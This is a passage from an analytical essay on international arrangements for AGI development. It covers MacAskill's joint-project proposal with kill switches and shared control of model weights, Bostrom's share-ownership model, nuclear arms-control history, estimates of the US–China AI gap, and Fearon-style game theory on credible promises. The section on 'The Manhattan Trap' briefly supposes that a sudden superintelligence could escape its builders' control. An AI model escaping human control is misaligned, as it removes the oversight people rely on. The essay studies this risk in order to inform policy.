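MacAskill thinks the United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a more secure supply of chips. Some American researchers might also be more willing to work for an international project than for a purely national one. The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China, close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or start a rival project modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker.

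According to Forethought, the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, which should strengthen their bargaining position. But that dependence could end once the United States had enough chips to build AGI, so the allies would need to bargain early. MacAskill suggests that they form their own coalition before negotiating with the United States, much as the Europeans did in 1963 and 1964. His proposed coalition does not include Taiwan, whose factories give it perhaps the most leverage.

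MacAskill admits that such threats are far from likely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close. A country that expected to lose all its power might take risks that now seem absurd. American officials who expected an intelligence explosion would then have more reason to avoid a confrontation, but also more reason to refuse anyone else a veto over the most valuable technology in the world. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely if officials expect an explosion, but he does not think it probable that they will.

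The US government would find the physical safeguards harder to accept than the voting terms. MacAskill concedes in a Forethought footnote that the United States could plausibly refuse to give foreign leaders kill switches. Even the vote on deployment could be hard for a president to defend during a crisis with China.

### Would the votes bind the host?

MacAskill proposes kill switches in case the United States loses a vote on deployment and sends soldiers to the datacenters on its territory, which would hold half of the project's chips. He also wants the founders to control the weights jointly.

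He suggests a method such as Shamir's Secret Sharing. The project would encrypt the weights and split the key into nine pieces, one for each founder, so that any six pieces would restore the key and any five would reveal nothing about it. The United States could not open a stored copy without five partners. But this would protect a model already running in Virginia much less than one in storage, because a datacenter has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and during training the weights change constantly on the chips.

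The partners would therefore have to rely mainly on the kill switches, and each switch would have to survive an attempt by the host to remove it. MacAskill mentions Lukas Finnveden's gentler version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Washington would probably prefer this, but it could then keep its own chips running after its partners had destroyed theirs.

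Bostrom describes a way to keep any one foreign government from shutting down the project alone. Several countries would each send the datacenters a regular signed message, and the machines would stop if too few arrived. For example, with nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to halt the project. Engineers would still have to build hardware that a determined host could not bypass.

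Without such hardware, the votes would bind the United States only as long as it wanted something from the other members. A recorded vote could still make a breach obvious, because a government that ignored a two-thirds majority could hardly claim that its obligation was unclear.

### Bostrom's alternative: sell shares

Bostrom's open global investment model would give foreigners a stake in AGI development through the stock market. In its fullest version, a single American company leads the development, and Bostrom would encourage even rivals such as China to buy its shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. In other versions, several companies compete, as they do now.

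Bostrom suggests classes of shares with the same claim on profits but 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, so owning a share would not always bring much influence. If the founders held 1 percent of all shares, with 1,000 votes each, and the public held the rest, with one vote each, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom prefers a wide distribution of both profits and votes, and suggests that the United States could offer high-vote shares to countries that agreed to rules on responsible AI.

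The US government would still regulate the company and could stop it from developing or releasing a model. In comments on the paper, Bostrom calls this a dual veto because both the company and the government would have to approve a dangerous step, whereas in a Manhattan Project the government alone would decide. Foreign shareholders could influence whether the company approves a step, but they would have no vote on the government's decisions, including any ban on exporting the best AI.

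Bostrom prefers this model mainly because it could start at once. Governments might need years to negotiate a treaty and fund a joint project, while companies already exist and have investors. Their leaders would also resist it less than nationalization. If AGI is only a few years away, an imperfect arrangement that is nearly in place may be better than a fairer one that arrives too late. He intends the model for the period before full superintelligence and says he is not very confident in it.

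In the August 2025 version of the paper, Bostrom adds a legal argument. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and the other countries then have no remedy in American courts. A foreign shareholder, by contrast, can sue under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. He acknowledges that the government has sometimes got around such protections, for example by freezing foreign assets in emergencies.

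A further weakness, which one of his own examples shows, is that the Fifth Amendment protects the value of an investment better than it protects a say in how the company uses its technology. In 1876–77 the US Army seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in breach of a treaty. The Supreme Court ruled this an illegal taking in 1980 and awarded about $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. Foreign shareholders in a seized AGI company could likewise win money long after losing any influence over AGI.

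Other governments might also prefer MacAskill's plan because an official partnership would give them more dignity, and because most tax on an American company's profits would go to the US government. Bostrom concedes both points and accepts that China would probably continue its own projects even if it owned shares. One commenter objected that Bostrom's model would reward founders and early investors who had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that governments should not confiscate what people earned under existing rules, but could tax enormous gains at higher rates.

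Such a company could later operate under a treaty. Bostrom suggests combining legal protections with shared control of datacenters. But if the US government nationalized the AI companies first, it would have to buy out or expropriate their foreign investors.

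## What became of the nuclear agreements the proposals cite

The proposals take most of their later steps from nuclear history. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* cites the Quebec Agreement as a model for allies, and Atoms for Peace, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as models for other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues base MAIM on nuclear deterrence. Some of these arrangements have lasted more than half a century, but the Quebec Agreement between the two closest allies, the United States and Britain, broke down in less than five years.

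### The Quebec Agreement and the 1946 Act

Britain started the first concerted bomb program, but it could not spare the resources during the war and joined the American one as a junior partner. The *Quebec Agreement*, signed on 19 August 1943, gave Britain a veto over the bomb's use and barred either government from passing information to a third party without the other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant. However, the American president would decide what commercial advantages Britain received after the war.

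Britain used its say over the bomb once, when it consented to the attack on Japan in July 1945. Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed in September 1944 that the two countries' full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt died the next April, leaving American officials without an authenticated copy. Britain sent a photocopy, but Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, questioned whether it was genuine, according to the UK Defence Journal.

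In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation", but they soon disagreed about what it meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memo by the State Department adviser Arneson, describes the dispute. Prime Minister Attlee wanted help with plutonium reactors, since Britain had given up its own work during the war. Truman replied that he had promised to share only basic science. His officials also worried that reactors in Britain would be too exposed to attack.

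Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Section 10 banned exchanges with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on restricted data to help a foreign country could be imprisoned for up to 20 years, or executed if they meant to injure the United States. The Senate had not seen the Quebec Agreement. Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, told Churchill in 1952 that if senators had seen it, "there would have been no McMahon Act", according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. A secret allied pact on AGI would carry the same risk, because a legislature that didn't know about the pact could pass a law that breaks it.

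Britain and the United States had agreed in July 1946 to divide new uranium ore equally, and British stocks piled up while the American program ran short. Washington reopened talks in November 1947, mainly to get the British ore. The resulting arrangement of 7 January 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement and so ended Britain's veto. According to Arneson, the United States then consistently obtained most of the available uranium, while Britain received information in nine agreed areas and would have liked more. Britain gained little from its control of a scarce material, perhaps because the Americans already had the bomb.

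Britain meanwhile made plans for its own weapon in January 1947 and tested one on 3 October 1952, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*. In July 1958 President Eisenhower signed amendments that made it possible again to share weapon designs with Britain, eight months after what Atomic Archive calls Britain's first truly successful thermonuclear test. The timing suggests that Britain regained access partly by showing it could build weapons without American help. But Eisenhower had also come to think the 1946 Act was a mistake, as the historian John Baylis notes. *42 USC 2161*, a section of the U.S. Code, still forbids exchanges of restricted nuclear data until international safeguards exist, though Congress has added exceptions.

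### The Baruch Plan and the order of the steps

The physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start talks on controlling the technology. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), the two leaders rejected international control, promised to keep collaborating, and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Eleven days later, the American science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

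Secretary of State James Byrnes took up the idea only in December 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe report in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that he had been more hawkish until he realized the bomb was not helping him negotiate with the Soviets. This is weak evidence against the hope that a lead in AI would let a country dictate terms, since the United States had very few bombs in 1945 and a superintelligence might give it far more power.

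Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes them as seeing "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied on inspection alone. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's fissionable raw materials and do all the dangerous work itself. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would be left far behind if the arrangement collapsed. MacAskill's plan to put half of an AGI project's computing power outside the United States has a similar rationale, but it would use only allied countries.

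Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a harsher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a different plan five days later. The main differences were as follows:

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First step** | Create the authority | Survey raw materials, including Soviet ones | Ban the bomb |
| **American bombs** | Transferred in phases once the authority exists | Given up at a late stage | Destroyed within three months |
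| **Dangerous work** | Run by the authority | Run by the authority, but with private mining and refining | Left to each state |
| **Violations** | Exposed through openness and cooperation | Punished swiftly, with no veto | Punished under national law, with the veto kept |

The American and Soviet governments each wanted the other to take the first large risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed secret information to the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, before the United States gave up anything. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then stopped. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs first and relied on Soviet law to keep the Soviet Union from building any. Baruch fought hardest over the Security Council veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was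 probably worthless, since the only real penalty for cheating would have been a threat of war.

In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. A better order of steps might not have saved the plan, because Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each enough to make the talks fail. They say the American and Soviet governments were both negotiating for propaganda by the middle of the year.

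American law allowed for a handover to international control, but the handover never happened. Under section 8 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, any later treaty or international agreement that Congress approved would override the Act, including its rules on secrecy and government ownership. A law founding an AGI project could contain the same clause, but it would have no effect until a president reached an agreement with a rival.

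### From the Soviet test to the IAEA

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Bush and Conant had been roughly right about the timing, but the test surprised most American intelligence and military planners. The United States responded with the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own three years later. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

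In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, Eisenhower made a more modest proposal than Baruch's. The nuclear powers would give uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity, and nobody would have to disarm first. Congress had to rewrite the 1946 Act the next year because it prohibited supplying fissionable material to any foreign government.

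The IAEA began work in July 1957. It never became the large uranium bank that Eisenhower had described, and its main job became checking that countries did not divert civilian material to weapons. It therefore relies on inspection, which the Acheson–Lilienthal report had called inadequate on its own. The report had proposed an authority that would own the world's mines and plants, but the IAEA does not own them.

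Sharing nuclear technology for peaceful use also helped spread nuclear weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. This is a clear precedent for O'Keefe's worry that countries might take AI chips or model weights and then leave the arrangement.

### The attacks Washington considered

Some people wanted to use force to keep the bomb from spreading. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in the late 1940s argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. Later, the US government seriously considered attacking China's nuclear program. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) traces those plans through declassified records.

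President Kennedy feared that a nuclear China would be "intolerable". In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to sign a test ban, ranging from propaganda and sabotage to air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. In their covering memo, the chiefs called open military force unrealistic because China might retaliate and might not keep a promise made under pressure. They thought Soviet cooperation would improve the odds but doubted that Moscow would offer it.

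In July, Kennedy still told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action. Harriman was going to Moscow to complete the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which left only underground tests legal. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb, since those without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest.

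Taiwan was more willing, and in September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, proposed commando raids on China's nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba, which he thought had relied more on hope than realistic planning. The two governments agreed to study the idea.

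In April 1964, five months after Kennedy's death, the State Department planner Robert Johnson became the first civilian official to analyze an attack in detail. He estimated that destroying the known sites would "buy some time", perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defenses. Washington might have missed some targets, and China could strike Taiwan or American bases in return. Johnson had already concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could do far more damage to China than China could do to the United States.

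On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let the Chinese nuclear test happen rather than launch an unprovoked attack alone. They still wanted to explore joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador turned them down ten days later. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

American analysts had misunderstood the program they were considering bombing. They assumed that the first bomb would use plutonium and thought they had found the reactor for it at Baotou. The bomb actually used enriched uranium, and the plant at Lanzhou, which they believed was behind schedule, had been producing suitable material since January. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant running. On 26 August the CIA still expected no test until after the end of the year, but the test took place within eight weeks.

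Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. They had the benefit of hindsight, since China turned out to be cautious with its bomb. The United States could also be patient because its arsenal was so much larger. A government that expected to lose its deterrent entirely might decide differently. The Soviet Union felt less secure by August 1969, when it threatened China's nuclear sites during border fighting, though it may not have intended to carry out the threat.

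### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the limits on missile defense

After China's test, a committee under the former Pentagon official Roswell Gilpatric advised President Johnson on how to stop more countries from getting the bomb. In its January 1965 report, the committee called for an international treaty and did not recommend attacking China. American and Soviet diplomats had been discussing such a treaty since 1962, but Washington's plans for its own allies had prevented an agreement.

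The United States had proposed a fleet of nuclear missiles under NATO control, partly to give West Germany a role in decisions about nuclear weapons. Moscow saw this as a way of giving West Germany access to the bomb. Kennedy had considered abandoning the fleet to get an agreement, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved. Washington eventually let the plan lapse. A joint AGI project could cause the same difficulty, since China might see the votes that reassure allies as giving more countries access to a decisive weapon.

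The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It allowed the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 to keep their weapons, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith, with no deadline. France and China did not join until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Even so, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s.

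American officials also justified new missile defenses by pointing to the long-range missiles they expected China to build in the 1970s. But defenses able to stop Soviet missiles would have threatened Moscow's ability to retaliate and given it a reason to build more missiles. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited each other to two defensive sites apiece, later reduced to one. Each could check the other's large radars and launchers by satellite, and promised not to interfere with that monitoring. The treaty created no international authority over either arsenal. It lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002.

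### What the order of events suggests

| Arrangement | Date | Countries that had tested a bomb | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement | August 1943 | 0 | Replaced in January 1948 |
| Baruch Plan | June 1946 | 1 | Never adopted |
| IAEA | July 1957 | 3 | Still operating |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | 4 | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | 5 | Still in force |
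| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | May 1972 | 5 | Ended in June 2002 |

The American nuclear monopoly did not produce international control. All the lasting agreements came after it ended, and no country that had tested a bomb gave it up under any of them. The Soviet Union most likely accepted these agreements because they required much less of it than the Baruch Plan would have. With its own arsenal, it could accept limits without depending on American goodwill, and both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

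The order of events does not prove that a monopoly prevents agreement. Satellites made compliance easier to check after 1960, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both sides. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early atomic period is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how decisions were made rather than relying on the outcome.

A supporter of a national AGI program could also read this history more hopefully. The United States built the bomb in a secret wartime project. Within 12 years of Hiroshima there was an international agency to inspect civilian nuclear material, and within 25 there was a treaty that most countries would eventually join. Washington could offer reactors, fuel and military protection in exchange for restraint largely because it had built the bomb first. On this view, the shared framework just needed time,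 and a government that leads in AI could build one too.

This is a fair argument for benefit-sharing, but it gives less support to a handover. The United States never put its own arsenal under international authority, and the framework mainly restricts countries without the bomb. The delay is also a problem, because Aschenbrenner expects only a year or two between the start of an intelligence explosion and superintelligence. An agency that arrived 12 years late would miss the period when it was most needed.

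### How far the analogy holds

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and seal the rooms where it is stored. AI model weights are harder to track because anyone with access to them can copy them. Inspectors could count chips instead, but a count would not show what the chips were computing.

The US government also had far more control over nuclear technology than it has over AI. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a federal commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could produce it. When American diplomats offered to put those plants under an international authority, they were offering government property. Private companies lead in AI, so a president would need legal power over them, or their consent, before making a similar offer.

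AI is already a major commercial technology, whereas nuclear energy had little civilian use in the 1940s and its economic value was unclear. Strict limits on AI would therefore cost businesses and consumers more than the ban on private reactors did in 1946, and governments would face more pressure to refuse them. But an offer to share AI's benefits would also be worth more, and countries could receive some of them at once. Countries that joined Atoms for Peace often waited years for a power plant.

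Zaidi and Dafoe point to some differences that could make agreement on AI easier. Today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and their economic systems are less opposed. But the negotiators of 1946 had seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and governments may have to decide about AI before any comparable demonstration.

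The value of nuclear weapons also levels off. Once a country can survive a first strike and still destroy its attacker, further warheads add little, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits in 1972. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which AI stops adding to a country's power. If there is none, even two equally matched rivals would have a strong reason to keep developing it, and the balance that made the later nuclear agreements possible might never emerge.

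## Whether the lead would last and the promise to share would be believed

Aschenbrenner and Amodei hope that a US lead in AI will lead to an agreement with rivals, which the American nuclear monopoly did not. The lead would have to last long enough for the United States to make its systems safe and agree on terms with other countries. Those countries would also have to believe that the United States would keep its promises once it no longer needed to.

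### How a pause uses up a lead

Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years, since a two-month lead would leave no time for safety. The simplest measure of a lead is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's present ability. By this measure, a leader that stops for three months loses three months of its lead whatever the rival's pace, because the measure already accounts for that pace.

A partial slowdown would use up less of the lead. Aschenbrenner suggests the project could devote a large fraction of its computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. If it devoted half its computing power to this for six months and its progress fell by half, it would lose three months.

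The table below follows an invented schedule in which the United States pauses for six months to check its systems, later delays one training run by three months because the safety tests are unclear, and then stops for four months while it negotiates with China. Aschenbrenner mentions delays of six and three months, but the four months of talks are a guess.

| Lead at the start | After the pause | After the delayed run | After the talks |
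|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 12 months | 6 | 3 | None |
| 7 months | 1 | None | None |
| 3 months | None | None | None |

Four months is probably optimistic for reaching an agreement. The United States and its partners signed the first Intelsat agreement two years after Congress acted, even though they were mostly friendly countries negotiating about satellites. The United States could keep building during the talks so that they didn't slow its program. But the danger would grow as the negotiations went on, and Chinese diplomats who saw their position worsen every week might suspect that the Americans were stalling.

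A theft could also end the lead before any pause began. Aschenbrenner imagines officials who want to delay a training run by three months because they no longer understand their own systems. They then learn that China has stolen the weights and started its own intelligence explosion.

### How far behind is China?

Nobody outside the two governments and their companies can directly compare the best American and Chinese systems. Researchers can instead compare closed models, which companies run on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best public closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between them is a rough estimate of the gap between the countries.

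In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model had first matched each major open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor had since reached 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November and grew by a day every day after that, so the measured gap depends partly on how recently a Chinese company has released a model.

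Epoch AI uses its own general index and averages the gap over the models released since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on how long a task a model can complete. Two other studies cover cybersecurity, which matters more to a military planner than what most general tests measure. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October 2026, assessed the newer GLM-5.3, which is also Chinese.

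| What it measures | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of task | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Barry | 6 to 7 months |

A six-month pause would use up most of these gaps. Other estimates are longer. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the historical range at six to 18 months, which is still less than two years.

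It is unclear whether the gap is growing. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models have been catching up on its tests. But Epoch AI's estimate has risen from an average of three months to four on the same index. On Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months, but trends this short are a poor basis for a forecast.

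Private models could make the true gap longer or shorter. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. If American companies are holding back more than Chinese ones, the American lead is longer than it looks. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private too. A government crash program would make the comparison even harder, because it would probably not publish its models or scores.

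Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling American models on a large scale. If Anthropic is right, part of the measured gap between American and Chinese models is the time needed to copy each new release. A secret American project would end this copying, and its lead might grow. China would then have a stronger reason to steal the weights, and Aschenbrenner warns that a stolen automated researcher would let China start an intelligence explosion without training its own AGI.

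The effect of chip controls is also uncertain. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce only 4 percent as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese laboratories have nevertheless stayed within months of the frontier. Anthropic attributes this to their talent, their use of distillation and their exploitation of loopholes in the controls. It thinks the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by preventing the distillation and closing the loopholes. But research ideas may spread quickly whatever the controls, and tighter rules would then gain less time. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has an interest in its own explanation. Its target also implies that the United States and its allies do not yet have a lead of 12 to 24 months.

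In 2024 Aschenbrenner was less confident about the US lead in chips than Anthropic is now. He estimated that Huawei's best AI chip gave a half to a third of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip, a gap he thought China could afford. China had also built about as much new electricity capacity over the previous decade as the United States has in total.

Faster research could make a lead of the same length matter far more. Suppose AI speeds up the leader's research tenfold, and a rival reaches the same point three months later. In those three months, the leader makes 30 months of progress at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too, so it stays three months behind, but the gap in ability is ten times as large. Aschenbrenner believes that a lead of only months could then be decisive. Yet a three-month pause would still erase it, so a lead could terrify a rival and still leave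 the leader too little time for safety work. If the rival lacked the chips to speed up as much, as Anthropic expects, the lead would also grow in calendar time.

### Why a promise may not bind the state that makes it

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why rational governments fight, since war destroys things they could have divided beforehand. One answer is that they hide their strength or exaggerate their willingness to fight. The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides may prefer a bargain to war, but one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it.

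In Fearon's model, state A is about to become stronger than state B. B could live with today's terms, but A will be able to demand better ones tomorrow, and B has no reason to trust a promise that it won't. B attacks while it still can if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning a war now and later, c is what a war would cost B, and δ is how much a state values next year compared with this year. If δ is 0.9 and A's chance of winning will rise only from 50 to 55 percent, the left side is slightly negative and B does not attack. If A's chance will instead rise from 50 to 95 percent, the left side is 0.355, and B attacks unless war would cost it more than 35.5 times the yearly value of everything in dispute. A nuclear war might well cost that much, and that could restrain even a desperate government.

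Powell (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie all three kinds of commitment problem that Fearon describes. An intelligence explosion could cause a larger and faster shift than any of Powell's or Fearon's historical examples.

In Fearon's account, two states can go to war even if neither is wicked or misunderstands the other, because the weaker one fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown. German leaders in 1914, for example, worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making.

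*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to superintelligence. A country that breaks a treaty usually risks losing trade and military partners. But if it had a decisive advantage over everyone else, other countries could no longer punish it, and only goodwill would make it keep its earlier promises. The post estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country which builds superintelligence on its own will gain such an advantage.

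*Please Don't Win the AI Race* asks American readers to imagine the positions reversed, with China's public models about six months ahead and nobody in Washington knowing what China has in secret. If Beijing offered medicines, money and a promise not to interfere, few American officials would agree to close their own program.

### How sure would a rival have to be?

Suppose a rival is deciding whether to give up its own superintelligence program in return for a share of the leader's benefits. It gains B if the leader keeps its promise and loses D if the leader breaks it. Refusing the offer is worth R, which can be negative, since a country that refuses may fall behind and face sanctions. If q is the chance that the leader keeps its promise, accepting is worth qB − (1 − q)D on average. The rival should accept only if that is at least R, or in other words if

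q ≥ (R + D)/(B + D)

Suppose the rival gains 10 if the leader keeps its word (B = 10), loses 90 if the leader breaks it (D = 90), and loses 20 by refusing the deal (R = −20). The rival then needs to be at least 70 percent sure that the leader will keep its word (q ≥ 70/100), even though a deal that is kept is much better for it than refusing.

The numbers are invented, but changing them shows which parts of an offer matter most.

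| Situation | B | D | R | Lowest acceptable q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original offer | 10 | 90 | −20 | 0.70 |
| Twice the benefits | 20 | 90 | −20 | 0.64 |
| Half the harm from a broken promise | 10 | 45 | −20 | 0.45 |
| Rival close behind, so refusing costs it nothing | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Rival far behind, so refusing costs it more | 10 | 90 | −50 | 0.40 |
| Rival far behind, and a broken promise also does more harm | 10 | 190 | −50 | 0.70 |

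Doubling the benefits hardly helps, because the rival mainly fears what happens if the leader cheats. Reducing that threat would help more than increasing the benefits, which is a problem for plans that rely on AI's enormous economic value to win other countries over.

A longer lead makes refusal less attractive to the rival, but it may leave the rival more exposed if the leader breaks its word. In the last row, these effects cancel out exactly. A very strong leader may also be more tempted to break its promise, which would lower q. The formula assumes that governments judge by average outcomes, but a government unwilling to gamble with its survival would demand more certainty than any of these figures.

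### "The Manhattan Trap"

A short lead and an unreliable promise would each be a reason to doubt that racing can lead to a good agreement. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further and argue that the usual reasons for racing imply that nobody should race. According to them, supporters of a race assume that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman ask what would follow if both assumptions were true, without defending either.

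War is the earliest danger. If China understood the stakes, it would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of this in only three situations:

- China has not noticed what superintelligence could do. But then the United States has no rival to beat.
- China does not know how far the American project has got. They think a project this large could not hide its progress.
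- China thinks it can still win. But then the race must be close, and the United States has no time to spend on safety.

The measured gaps of three to seven months suggest that the third situation is the most realistic at present. If so, a longer American lead would give more time for safety but also raise the risk of attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

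A state that avoided war would still have to keep control of the superintelligence it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence could give a decisive advantage only if AI improved very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden jump would also leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is overall, but argue that it is more likely in a world where a race would be justified.

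Even a system under perfect control could harm the country that built it. If it could defeat China's armed forces, the few people commanding it would have a similar advantage over other Americans, which would make a coup easier. A project that worked quickly and in secret would give the public little chance to prevent one.

From these dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

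| One state's choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. This supports their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

The 11 percent figure depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only state that holds back. Katzke and Futerman score this outcome 0, just one point below a race, although they also describe being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If it were −90 and the other payoffs stayed the same, a state would need to be about 92 percent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. They could reply that a race may end in war or extinction and is almost as bad as losing. Scoring a race at −80 as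 well would lower the figure to about 56 percent, still much more than 11.

In another of their examples, a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise, which it considers just as bad. If the government cares only about its survival, it will race despite the risk. An agreement could change its decision by bringing the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, so moderately good verification would be enough in this case.

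Fearon also discusses this kind of game, under its older name, the stag hunt, and thinks two states could easily solve it by talking. If so, governments that keep racing may not see the payoffs as Katzke and Futerman do. The pair would probably answer that political leaders have not yet understood the danger. They believe that the main obstacle to an agreement is a lack of political will, and that fear of conflict might be enough to enforce one once leaders were aware of the risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

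Katzke and Futerman do not expect arms control to work for AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are too hard to tell apart. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, since they expect such a project to need the very largest datacenters and think no economy would yet depend on it. This distinction may be hard to maintain, because companies train their best general models to sell them and need chips both to train new models and to serve customers. They concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or learned to train models with much less computing power.

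### Could anything make the promise credible?

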